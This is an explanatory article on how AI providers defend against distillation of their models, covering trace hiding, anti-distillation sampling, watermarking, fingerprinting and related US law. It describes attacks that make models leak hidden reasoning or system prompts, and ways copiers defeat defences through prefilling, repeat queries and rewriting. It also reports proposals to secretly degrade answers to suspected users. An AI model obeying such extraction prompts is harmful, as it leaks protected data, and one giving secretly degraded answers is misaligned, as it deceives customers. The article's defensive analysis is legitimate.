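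The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust and some other claims when they share signs of a cybersecurity threat under its rules. They must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, so it might not cover distillation by a customer using its real name, though it would probably cover the use of stolen payment cards. Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, so companies can't assume its protection will last.

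Privacy law restricts how companies share indicators. In the EU, network addresses and payment details can be personal data. A company may have a legitimate security reason to share them, but it should share only what it needs to. Replacing a card number with a scrambled code doesn't make it anonymous, because someone who knows the method can scramble every possible card number until one matches. Companies can prevent outsiders from doing this by adding a secret key to the method. They can also share the repeated part of a prompt without the customer's own text.

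A mistake can do more damage when providers share it. Suppose Oxlode's hosting vendor passes on the network address of a broker that it wrongly suspects. If three other companies block the address without checking, the broker loses four services and has to work out where the accusation began. Each warning should therefore include its issuer, supporting evidence and expiry date, and the sender should tell every recipient if it turns out to be wrong.

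## Making answers harder to learn from and copies easier to prove

A copier who gets past account limits and monitoring still has to train a student model on the answers. Providers can use anti-distillation methods, which change or withhold part of each answer so that the student learns less from it. They can also use provenance methods, which leave evidence, such as a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text), that may show up later in a model trained on the answers.

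Making answers harder to learn from and making copies easier to prove are separate aims, though people often confuse them. A watermark can work perfectly even if the student model becomes as good as its teacher, and preventing a student from learning much doesn't necessarily make it traceable. Oxlode, the invented cargo-claims company, would care most about weakening students if it feared losing brokers next year, but about evidence if it planned to sue.

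### Hiding the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is good training data because it shows a student model how to reach an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both return summaries of their reasoning models' traces, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). To test this defense, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Those that saw exact traces did better than those that saw summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

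Copiers respond by trying to make the model repeat its hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, this worked in 54.0 per cent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, collecting 800,000 traces, about the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small reasoning models, would take about 1.5 million attempts on the older model and 400 million on the newer one. But a real copier may find methods that OpenAI's testers didn't try. OpenAI now scans what the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning, and its API discards hidden reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message in the conversation.

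According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, Anthropic considers its protection of reasoning traces about as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic has reported a cut of 90 to 99 per cent in what distillers collect, but a copier can still learn from Claude's final answers.

Hiding traces also hurts customers. O'Shei points out that they pay for the hidden tokens and may need them to notice an AI agent going wrong before it does something destructive. A provider could keep the full trace and release it when a customer disputes a result. A broker could then see why Oxlode's model refused a particular claim, while a copier would have to dispute thousands of claims to collect a useful number of traces.

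### Nine defences in DistillGuard

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of altering a teacher model's answers. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same developer. The student trained on answers to 10,000 prompts: 3,000 on maths, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 on general subjects. Jiang then tested the student and measured how much each defence damaged the teacher's answers. The last column is based on those measurements.

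| Change to the answers | Student's maths score (%) | Student's code score (%) | Student's conversation score (out of 10) | Correct maths answers customers receive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 78 |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 78 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72 |
| Wrong answers to 5% of prompts | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 75 |
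| Wrong answers to 15% | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 68 |
| Wrong answers to 30% | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60 |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68 |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 75 |
| Worked steps removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 13 |

Many of the differences between students could be due to chance. The code test has 164 problems, so a rise from 91.5 to 93.9 per cent is only four more correct solutions. The harm to customers is clearer, since wrong answers to 30 per cent of prompts lowered their maths score by 18 points but the student's by about one.

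The last column suggests that something went wrong in the test of removing the worked steps, the only defence that looks strong. Removing only the steps should leave correct final answers correct, yet customers' accuracy fell from 78 to 13 per cent. The program probably lost or garbled many of the final answers too. Jiang treats the fall as a drawback of hiding reasoning, but a commercial reasoning model hides its reasoning and still returns a complete answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how hiding traces affects either copiers or customers.

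Jiang also doesn't give the student's score before distillation, saying only that it was above 31.4 per cent in maths. Qwen's developers reported 75.5 per cent for this model on the full version of the maths test, using their own prompts. If the student started near that level in Jiang's tests, training on even unaltered answers made it worse at maths, so there was no gain for the defences to prevent.

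### Sampling that misleads a student

Antidistillation sampling (ADS), published in 2025, changes how the server picks each token. It uses a small stand-in student model to estimate which plausible tokens would most harm a model trained on them, and makes those tokens more likely. In the original tests, students lost about 40 per cent of their accuracy when the teacher lost 20 per cent, which is already a large drop for the teacher's customers.

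Libon and colleagues repeated the test with the same models and 5,231 school maths problems, but assumed a more capable copier. Cleaning up the collected text before training was enough to recover much of the student's lost accuracy, and the student improved on its starting score at all five settings tested. Without the cleanup, the stronger settings left the student worse than before training, so a sensible copier would have thrown the answers away.

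They then allowed more queries than there were problems, so the copier could ask again after a wrong answer. With twice as many queries as problems, the student did almost as well at the three weakest settings as one trained on ordinary answers. Some APIs also let customers write the beginning of the model's answer. When the copier wrote a one-word beginning and had a higher query limit, the student did almost as well at all five settings.

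Giving the copier extra queries is reasonable, because customers need them too. If each answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, a customer who needs a right answer has to ask 1.25 times on average. But to replace wrong answers, the copier has to know which ones are wrong. Cargo claims don't come with an answer key as school maths problems do, so a rival of Oxlode would gain less from asking again.

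Anyone who claims that such a defence works should therefore state how many queries and different prompts the copier had, and which API settings. Libon and colleagues warn that a provider that ignores these limits may be worse off than with no defence, because it stops looking for a better one. Anthropic removed the option to write the beginning of Claude's answers from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, but DeepSeek's API still offers it, so the same defence could work well at one company and fail at the other.

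### Giving many accounts the same random choices

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but controls the random numbers the server uses to pick each token. The server chooses these numbers based on the subject of the request and how many times the account has already asked about it.

Suppose Oxlode's model gives "pay" a probability of 67 per cent, "query" 24 and "refuse" 9. The server draws a number from 0 to 100 and answers "pay" if it is below 67, "query" if it is between 67 and 91, and "refuse" otherwise. A broker who asks five times gets five separate draws, as before. But if 50 accounts each ask about the same claim for the first time, they all share one draw, so a copier who controls them pays for 50 answers and gets the same one each time.

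In the simplest case, the error from a limited sample shrinks with the square root of the number of independent answers. If 50 accounts each collect the same 200 answers, the copier has 10,000 answers but only 200 different ones. The error is then about seven times as large as it would be with 10,000 independent answers, since the square root of 50 is about 7.1.

Diao and colleagues report what their students could do before distillation, so a reader can calculate how much of the gain the defence prevented.

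| Student and test | Before distillation (%) | After ordinary answers (%) | After answers with shared random numbers (%) | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 43.59 | 73.39 | 62.72 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, school maths | 23.70 | 73.16 | 60.13 | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition maths | 13.54 | 28.18 | 22.47 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, competition maths | 6.20 | 32.66 | 27.57 | 81% |
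| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 56.70 | 71.95 | 65.20 | 56% |

The students kept more than half of their gains in every test. In places, the paper's text makes the defence look stronger than the scores do. For example, the text gives the first student's remaining gain as 11.2 points, but calculating it from the scores gives 19.1.

The experiment probably favoured the defence, because the copier asked ten versions of every question. A copier who asked about a wider range of subjects would get fewer shared draws. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that a copier might work out how the server groups subjects.

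This method has an advantage over altered answers because the provider doesn't have to decide who is a copier, and a customer with one account loses nothing. But researchers who test a model through many accounts would see less variety than the model normally produces. Diao and colleagues recommend giving these researchers separate access without the shared numbers.

### Six ways of copying and ten defences

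In their October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested six distillation methods on the same pair of Llama models, with 1,000 queries each. Four methods used questions from a shared pool, mostly real chat prompts. Model Leeching put questions from the pool into templates, and QEDKS generated new questions and follow-ups.

| Method | How the student learns | Average accuracy on six tests (%) | Similarity to the teacher's answers |
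|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Imitates the teacher's answers | 61.10 | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Imitates only the part that answers the question | 61.05 | 0.073 |
| LoRD | Compares its own answers with the teacher's | 57.41 | 0.289 |
| SODA | Learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 61.12 | 0.338 |
| GAD | Tries to fool a program that tells the two apart | 55.80 | 0.148 |
| QEDKS | Imitates answers to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.10 | 0.349 |

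On the similarity scale, identical text scores 1 and unrelated text scores roughly 0. Model Leeching's student solved almost as many problems as the best student but wrote very differently from the teacher, so accuracy and similarity need separate tests.

To test the ten defences, Liu and colleagues switched to a Qwen teacher with 72 billion weights and a Qwen student with 7 billion. Three of the defences alter answers: ADS; DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer to make its answers harder to imitate; and Trace Rewriting, which uses a model to rewrite each finished answer. The team tested these three against only three of the six copying methods.

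| Copying method | Student's accuracy with unaltered answers (%) | With ADS (%) | With DOGe (%) | With Trace Rewriting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62 | 56.79 | 56.55 | 57.28 |
| QEDKS | 63.34 | 59.83 | 63.77 | 62.56 |
| SODA | 57.68 | 58.26 | 57.48 | 57.09 |

ADS lowered the QEDKS student's accuracy by 3.5 points. Every other change was about one point or less, and two students did slightly better with altered answers. The benchmark doesn't measure how much the altered answers would have harmed customers.

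Three other defences, MMD, SEAT and PRADA, looked for signs of copying in the queries. MMD and SEAT flagged every batch of QEDKS's generated questions, but MMD flagged none of SeqKD's batches of natural-looking questions and SEAT flagged 5 per cent. PRADA flagged 5 per cent of SeqKD's batches and none of QEDKS's. The false-alarm rates are almost meaningless because they are based on only four batches of honest queries. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would have about a 6 per cent chance of flagging none of the four.

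### The missing starting score

Liu and colleagues don't report how their students scored before distillation, so an accuracy of 61 per cent could be a large gain or no gain. Several of their other results suggest that most students barely changed.

The SeqKD student scored 60.70 per cent with 100 queries and 60.54 per cent with 10,000. The settings for the 100-query run allowed about four small adjustments to the student's weights, so 60.70 is probably close to its score before distillation. On the school maths test, the student scored 84.84 per cent after SeqKD distillation. Meta had reported 84.5 per cent for the same Llama model, using different prompts.

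Liu and colleagues asked the teacher and several other models, including the Qwen students, the same 508 multiple-choice questions. The students' starting model chose the teacher's answer 27.8 per cent of the time. After distillation, the SeqKD and SODA students did so slightly less often, at 25.2 and 25.4 per cent. Only the QEDKS student agreed with the teacher much more often, at 46.7 per cent, and it was also the only student that ADS noticeably weakened.

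These defences may therefore have looked weak because there was little copying to stop. The results are better evidence about copying with 1,000 queries and light training than about a campaign with millions of exchanges.

A fair test needs the student model's score before distillation, after training on ordinary answers, and after training on altered ones. If these are 50, 70 and 60 per cent, the defence has blocked half of the gain, but comparing only the last two scores would show a 14 per cent reduction. The test also needs to measure the accuracy of the answers customers receive, and to repeat the training several times to show how much scores vary by chance.

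### How a student can inherit a watermark

A server can watermark text by combining the last few tokens with a secret key and using the result to mark part of the vocabulary. In the version Liu and colleagues tested, called Radioactivity, the server marks a quarter of all tokens and adds 2 to their logits. The marked set changes with each token, so a reader sees nothing unusual, but someone with the key can count the marked tokens.

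In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 250 would be marked, with a standard deviation of about 14. A count of 350 would be strong evidence of the watermark. A student model trained on watermarked text may pick up a much weaker preference for marked tokens. If 26 per cent of the student's tokens were marked instead of 25, the provider would need about 17,000 tokens of the student's output to get a difference of three standard deviations.

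A watermark can also change a short answer. If Oxlode's server marked "query" and added 2 to its logit, the probability of that answer would rise from 24 to about 70 per cent. Oxlode should therefore watermark only the letter that explains the decision.

The benchmark also tested GINSEW, which hides a wave-like pattern in the model's probabilities, and ADFP, which steers word choice towards a secret pattern that students should inherit. ADFP detected no signal in the SeqKD and SODA students, and GINSEW's scores were practically zero for every student.

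Radioactivity's results are p-values. A p-value is the chance of a signal at least as strong as the one observed if the model had never learned from the watermark, so a small one suggests copying.

| Copying method | Student trained on ordinary answers | Student trained on watermarked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.0000000261 | 0.0000000254 |

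The QEDKS student trained on watermarked answers has a p-value of about one in 39 million, but the student that never saw the watermark has nearly the same p-value, about one in 38 million. Without the second student for comparison, a company could have accused an innocent developer and felt certain it was right.

Repetition may explain the error. If a model keeps using a phrase that happens to contain marked tokens, the detector can count the same coincidence hundreds of times, treating each repeat as new evidence.

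Larger campaigns might leave a clearer signal. Diao and colleagues note that the 2024 study introducing Radioactivity detected a watermark even when only a small fraction of the training text contained it. A copier can try to remove the watermark by having another program rewrite the answers, but this also makes the student less similar to its teacher. In the benchmark, rewriting cut the Radioactivity student's similarity from 0.377 to 0.173 with one program and 0.088 with another. The test can't show whether rewriting removes a watermark, because the student had no clear signal even without rewriting.

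### Fingerprint tests on a suspect model

In a fingerprint test, the provider asks its own model and the suspect model the same questions and looks for unusual agreement. The provider does not need to change its model's answers. The benchmark tested DuFFin, its tenth defence, this way with the 508 multiple-choice questions, on the three students and on four models that had not been trained on the teacher's answers in the experiment.

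| Model | Trained on the teacher's answers in the experiment | Agreement with the teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7 |
| QEDKS student | Yes | 46.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | No | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the students' starting model | No | 27.8 |
| SODA student | Yes | 25.4 |
| SeqKD student | Yes | 25.2 |

Any cut-off low enough to catch the QEDKS student would also flag two of the four other models as copies. In a random pairing of a student with one of the other models, the student would have the higher agreement only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

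Capable models often agree because their answers are correct. The two closest models also came from the same developer as the teacher. A better test would use questions that the teacher gets wrong in odd ways that other models don't. If Oxlode's model regularly mistook one obscure shipping term for another, and a rival's model made the same mistake, that would be worth investigating. A dozen such shared mistakes would be much better evidence than hundreds of shared correct answers, unless both models had learned the mistakes from the same public source.

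### Secretly worse answers for suspects

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers. If the provider is highly confident in its suspicion, its options include reducing how deeply the model reasons and sending requests to a less capable model, according to CyberInsider. The provider would not tell the user, according to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese* (Hsiao, DIGITIMES, 2026).

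The best argument for secrecy is that a blocked copier knows to open another account, while one that gets poor answers may keep paying for them and start to doubt everything it has collected. But the agencies say the accused companies already run quality checks to detect altered answers. A change big enough to ruin a student model is easier to notice, and a subtle one may have little effect, as with the wrong answers in DistillGuard. Answering with a weaker model seems more promising because the student would learn from a worse teacher, but neither DistillGuard nor the October benchmark tested that.

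Even good detection would lead a provider to give some honest customers altered answers. In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million accounts, two separate checks together flagged about 18,000 fraudulent accounts and 2,000 honest ones. If each of those honest customers sent 100 requests, and the altered answers included five extra errors per hundred, they would receive 10,000 additional wrong answers. One of these might lead a broker to refuse a valid claim. Researchers who run thousands of test questions could also be flagged by mistake and publish results that don't reflect the model ordinary customers use.

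A provider can use some of these defences honestly. It can label a summary of reasoning as a summary, announce that it watermarks text without revealing the key, and tell a customer that it has moved the account to a smaller model. It can't honestly send a weaker model's answer under the stronger model's name, or present a deliberate mistake as its best answer. Disclosing these practices in the terms of service wouldn't fix this, because the customer would still believe the particular answer.

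The provider can't tell which of its suspects are innocent, so it should refuse or limit service openly rather than answer dishonestly, even though a copier using false names may not be owed an honest answer. This gives up the chance to waste a copier's money.

Companies have already used hidden measures. Source code for Claude Code that leaked in March 2026 showed that Anthropic's API could silently add descriptions of fake tools to some sessions, according to Libon and colleagues. Anthropic said in June that its interventions are visible to the user, so it may have changed this practice.

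### How strong the evidence should be

Suppose a provider tests 1,000 newly released models, 20 of which were trained on its answers without permission. Its test detects 80 per cent of these copies. The number of false accusations depends on how often the test flags one of the other 980 models.

| False-alarm rate | Copies detected | Innocent models flagged | Share of flagged models that are copies |
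|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| 0.01% | 16 | 0.1 | 99% |

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent might justify a private question to the developer. For a public accusation, a sensible limit would be 0.01 per cent across all the tests the provider tried. Ten separate tests at 0.1 per cent each would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 1 per cent.

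A provider can't establish such a low rate by testing a few innocent models. Even testing 300 without a false alarm would show only that the rate is probably below 1 per cent. With a watermark, the provider can use decoy keys. It runs the detector on the suspect's text with the real key and with 9,999 random keys that it has never used. If the suspect model is innocent, the real key has only a one in 10,000 chance of getting the highest score. Repeated phrases wouldn't cause a false alarm, because they would affect the decoys in the same way. The provider should choose the real key at random and lodge it with an independent party before using it, so that nobody can suspect the provider of picking a key afterwards because it scored well.

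Even a clear watermark shows only that the model learned from marked text. Its developer may have collected answers that other people had posted online, or bought a dataset without knowing where it came from. A rival might also have forged the watermark, a risk that Liu and colleagues mention. A provider could narrow down the source by watermarking each large customer's answers with a different key. If the suspect model carried the watermark for one account, and the logs showed that this account had collected 500,000 answers, the case against the developer would be much stronger. The provider would still need to connect the account to the developer, through payment records or documents that it might get only by going to court.

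## Taking a copier to court

A provider that has traced copied answers to a company can sue it, usually on several grounds because each could fail for a different reason. In 2025, for example, the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused its rival Pathway Medical of trade secret theft, hacking, circumvention of access controls, breach of contract and unfair competition.

By the summer of 2026 no large developer was known to have sued over distillation, though one may have since. Anthropic's February complaint was about its terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* points out that Anthropic didn't accuse the Chinese developers of anything definitively illegal.

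### Who agreed to the terms

For breach of contract, the provider must prove that the defendant accepted its terms, broke them and caused a loss. The breach may be clear. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) collected the main developers' terms, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all forbade customers to use their services to build competing models. Meta's licence for Llama 2 banned using the model's output to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban for Llama 3.1 and instead asked that the names of derived models begin with "Llama".

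A provider can easily show that a customer accepted its terms if the customer ticked a box, even under a false name, as long as it can prove who was behind the account. A hard-to-find link to the terms usually isn't enough. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge held that Meta's terms didn't cover a company that collected public posts without logging in. An API that requires a key mostly avoids this problem.

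A provider has a harder case against a developer that buys answers from a reseller, because the developer may never have accepted the provider's terms and a contract binds only the parties to it. The provider can sue the reseller. It can also accuse the developer of interfering with the reseller's contract, but it must prove that the developer knew of the contract and deliberately caused the breach. Henderson and Lemley add that most AI terms don't stop customers from sharing answers, so a customer who runs queries for someone else may not be in breach. A provider could fix this by forbidding customers to pass answers to anyone who will train a model on them.

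### Whether copyright law displaces the contract

A copier who did agree to the terms can still argue that federal copyright law overrides them. The Copyright Act preempts, or cancels, rights under state law, including contract law, that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts ask whether the claim requires proof of something extra that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, but they disagree about what counts.

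In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence on a database of telephone listings. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Courts that follow this reasoning almost never find a contract claim preempted. The federal appeals court in New York took the opposite view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that Genius was trying to enforce a right equivalent to copyright. Henderson and Lemley consider this situation almost identical to distillation, because a model's developer probably doesn't own the model's answers either.

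Judge William Alsup used a different argument in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), asking whether X's terms conflicted with the purposes of copyright law. Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from X, which holds only a non-exclusive licence to what its users write. Alsup found three conflicts. X was claiming a right to exclude others that it didn't have. Its terms would have overridden fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. They would also have restricted material that Congress left free, such as user names and likes. Henderson and Lemley argue that bans on competing models conflict with copyright law's purposes in all three ways, since developers tell customers that the customers own the answers, and developers themselves rely on fair use to train on other people's work.

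Competition law may add to the difficulty. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it offers access on condition that the customer won't compete.

### Replies to Henderson and Lemley

*Bright Data* is a trial judge's ruling, which other judges need not follow. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) says the result might have been different if X had owned the posts or held an exclusive licence. That won't help a developer whose terms give customers ownership of the model's answers. The law professor Guy Rub welcomed the ruling in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. He notes that Alsup's approach let the judge avoid many appeals court decisions in the same region that had rejected the more usual preemption defence.

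Alsup also said he wasn't concerned with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A signed business agreement therefore has a better chance in court than terms that millions of people click through. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes how companies use such contracts to decide who benefits from what an AI system learns. In one such dispute, the legal publisher Fastcase says that Alexi, which had licensed its database, used it to train a competing research product. Alexi denied any breach, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025).

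The most useful ruling for AI developers went against Anthropic. Reddit sued the company in a California state court for collecting Reddit users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026). She held that Reddit's ban on commercial scraping imposed duties beyond those of copyright law. If Anthropic had won, a company that distilled Claude could have cited the ruling to challenge Anthropic's own terms.

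Thompson decided only which court should hear the case and did not rule on whether Anthropic broke the terms. Part of her reasoning also depended on the privacy of Reddit's users, which has no obvious parallel when a company sells a model's answers. For now, a contract term that bans building competing models is probably enforceable against a business that signed it, at least in courts that follow *ProCD*, but it is doubtful that the term would hold against someone who only clicked to accept it.

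A term that no court would enforce can still have an effect, because a researcher or start-up that can't afford a lawyer may obey it. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable terms in their contracts.

### Putting a figure on the loss

Alsup's second reason for rejecting part of X's case was that X had not alleged any damage from the unauthorised access, MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* reports. Under California law, a breach of contract that causes no damage gives no right to sue. A distiller has usually paid for its answers, so the provider has to show a further loss, such as customers who switched to the copy.

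A provider's terms can set the damages for a breach in advance. X's terms now set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million in a day. Courts enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a punishment. A court could also order the defendant to stop using the service. An order to stop using the student model would help the provider more, but would be harder to get for a breach of contract alone.

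### Whether an answer can give away a trade secret

A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out. The owner must also prove that the defendant obtained it by improper means or used it knowing that someone else had obtained it that way. Weights that a provider keeps private fit this definition well, so a company that steals them has little defence.

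Distillation is a harder case because US law allows reverse engineering, which means buying a product and studying it to learn how it works. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* says the provider's best reply is that the secret is everything the model learned at great expense, and that the provider deliberately sold access to the model without releasing the model itself. The article treats as an open question whether breaking a ban in the provider's terms turns lawful reverse engineering into theft.

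Using false names strengthens the provider's case, because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lists misrepresentation among improper means. But the provider still has to identify the secret. Gershenson and Pope (2026) ask in *Trade Secrets 2026* what remains secret if any user with an account can get it by asking. Each time Oxlode, the invented cargo-claims company, explains to a broker why it refused a claim, it reveals some of its adjusters' judgement, which the broker is free to remember.

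The closest decided case is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife ran a website where anyone could get life insurance quotes. A rival used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held that this could be improper even though each quote was public, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". In 2024 the same court upheld a judgment for Compulife.

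The bot in *Compulife* sent about 124 requests a second. The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported averaged about 19 a second, also far more than one person could send. But Compulife's website was meant for people looking up quotes by hand, while companies sell API access for software to use. A defendant could fairly argue that a provider that charges by the million tokens invites automated queries. The rival also copied part of Compulife's actual database, while a distiller gets newly written answers and never sees the weights. *Compulife* therefore helps a provider most against a copier who used false accounts to get around a volume limit.

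A defendant may also say that it used the answers to test its own model, not to train it. Elon Musk made a similar argument in court in 2026. According to Beck Reed Riden, he admitted that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. Testing and training can look the same in a provider's logs, so the case may depend on the defendant's training records.

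The provider must also connect the defendant to the wrongdoing. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI for the second time. She held that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

A successful plaintiff can recover both its losses and the copier's gains, as long as it doesn't count the same money twice. If the copying was wilful, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. The court can also forbid the copier from using what it took, and that order might cover the student model.

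### What became of OpenEvidence's lawsuits

OpenEvidence's suits came closest to testing these arguments on a language model. The company alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompts meant to make OpenEvidence's model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that govern the model's behaviour. Extracting a system prompt isn't distillation, and a system prompt is easier to identify as a secret than a model's general ability because it is a specific text.

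Pathway replied that typing prompts into a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. In its motion to dismiss, Pathway (2025) also argued that OpenEvidence had failed to identify a trade secret and that the hacking law doesn't apply to public websites.

Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped its case against Pathway in October 2025 before a judge decided who was right. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to press the same allegations in its separate suit against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

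That left only the Doximity case. The latest development Law360 lists in *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* is from 25 November 2025, when two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts for a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation".

### Who owns answers and weights

To sue for copyright infringement, a provider must own a protected work and show that the defendant copied it. The US Copyright Office protects only what a human author created. It compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, so even the customer who wrote the prompt usually owns no copyright in the answer. Developers also assign their customers any rights they have in the answers. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) suggests that distillation may therefore be closer to learning than to theft, at least under copyright law.

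Henderson and Lemley think weights are probably unprotected too, because they are numbers set by an automated process and serve a function. The best counterargument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote. Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites hosting its leaked Llama weights in 2023, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients objected. Copyright in weights would help against someone who steals them, but not against someone who distills the model, because the resulting student model has different weights.

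ROSS Intelligence trained a competing legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for Thomson Reuters. It held that the headnotes were original enough to protect, and that ROSS's use of them wasn't fair use because ROSS aspired to compete directly and used them for a highly similar purpose. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", though some people have read more into the ruling than the court decided.

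That seems to describe a distiller well, but human editors wrote the headnotes. A company that trains on Claude's answers can argue that the answers aren't protected work, and if a court agreed, it would not reach the question of fair use. The court also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the fair use reasoning in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* to matter for generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to protect the headnotes and that its decision harmed fair use. If Madigan is right, the reasoning will mostly affect AI developers as defendants, because they have trained on a great deal of human writing but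 own little copyright in what their models produce.

The ruling could help Oxlode if a rival's model repeats paragraphs that Oxlode's adjusters wrote for their claims manual. Oxlode can sue over those paragraphs. It should register the manual with the Copyright Office before any copying begins, so that it can claim a fixed sum instead of having to prove its actual losses or the rival's profits. A court could order the rival to stop its model from repeating the text, but would be unlikely to ban the whole model over a few paragraphs.

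### False accounts and evaded blocks

Since the Supreme Court's *Van Buren* ruling, a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) depends mainly on whether the defendant got past a barrier to access. The claim is therefore stronger against some of the ways copiers get access than against others.

| What the copier did | Strength of a CFAA claim |
|---|---|
| Used a stolen key | Strong |
| Opened new accounts after a ban and a letter telling it to stop | Fairly strong, because of *Facebook v. Power Ventures* |
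| Signed up under a false name for a service open to the public | Uncertain |
| Used its own account to build a competing model | Weak |

The third row matters most for the campaigns Anthropic has described. A provider that blocks a whole country and checks identities can say that it restricted access and the copier lied to get in. The copier will answer that anyone with an email address and a payment card could join. A provider can improve its position by writing to the copier as soon as it identifies the company, since any account the copier opened later would then look like Power Ventures' continued access to Facebook.

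Even a strong CFAA claim may bring in little money. The Act mainly compensates for the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in, not for customers lost to a better competitor. Facebook sued Power Ventures in 2008 and won about $80,000 in 2017, along with an order to stay off Facebook's computers, which was probably worth more than the money.

A claim under Section 1201, which bans getting around access controls, could bring a larger award because a court can grant $200 to $2,500 for each act. If each of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report counted as one act, the minimum award would be $4.8 million. But the section protects only access to copyrighted works, and a model's answers probably don't qualify. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that a model's refusals count as access controls, since users can get past them by accident.

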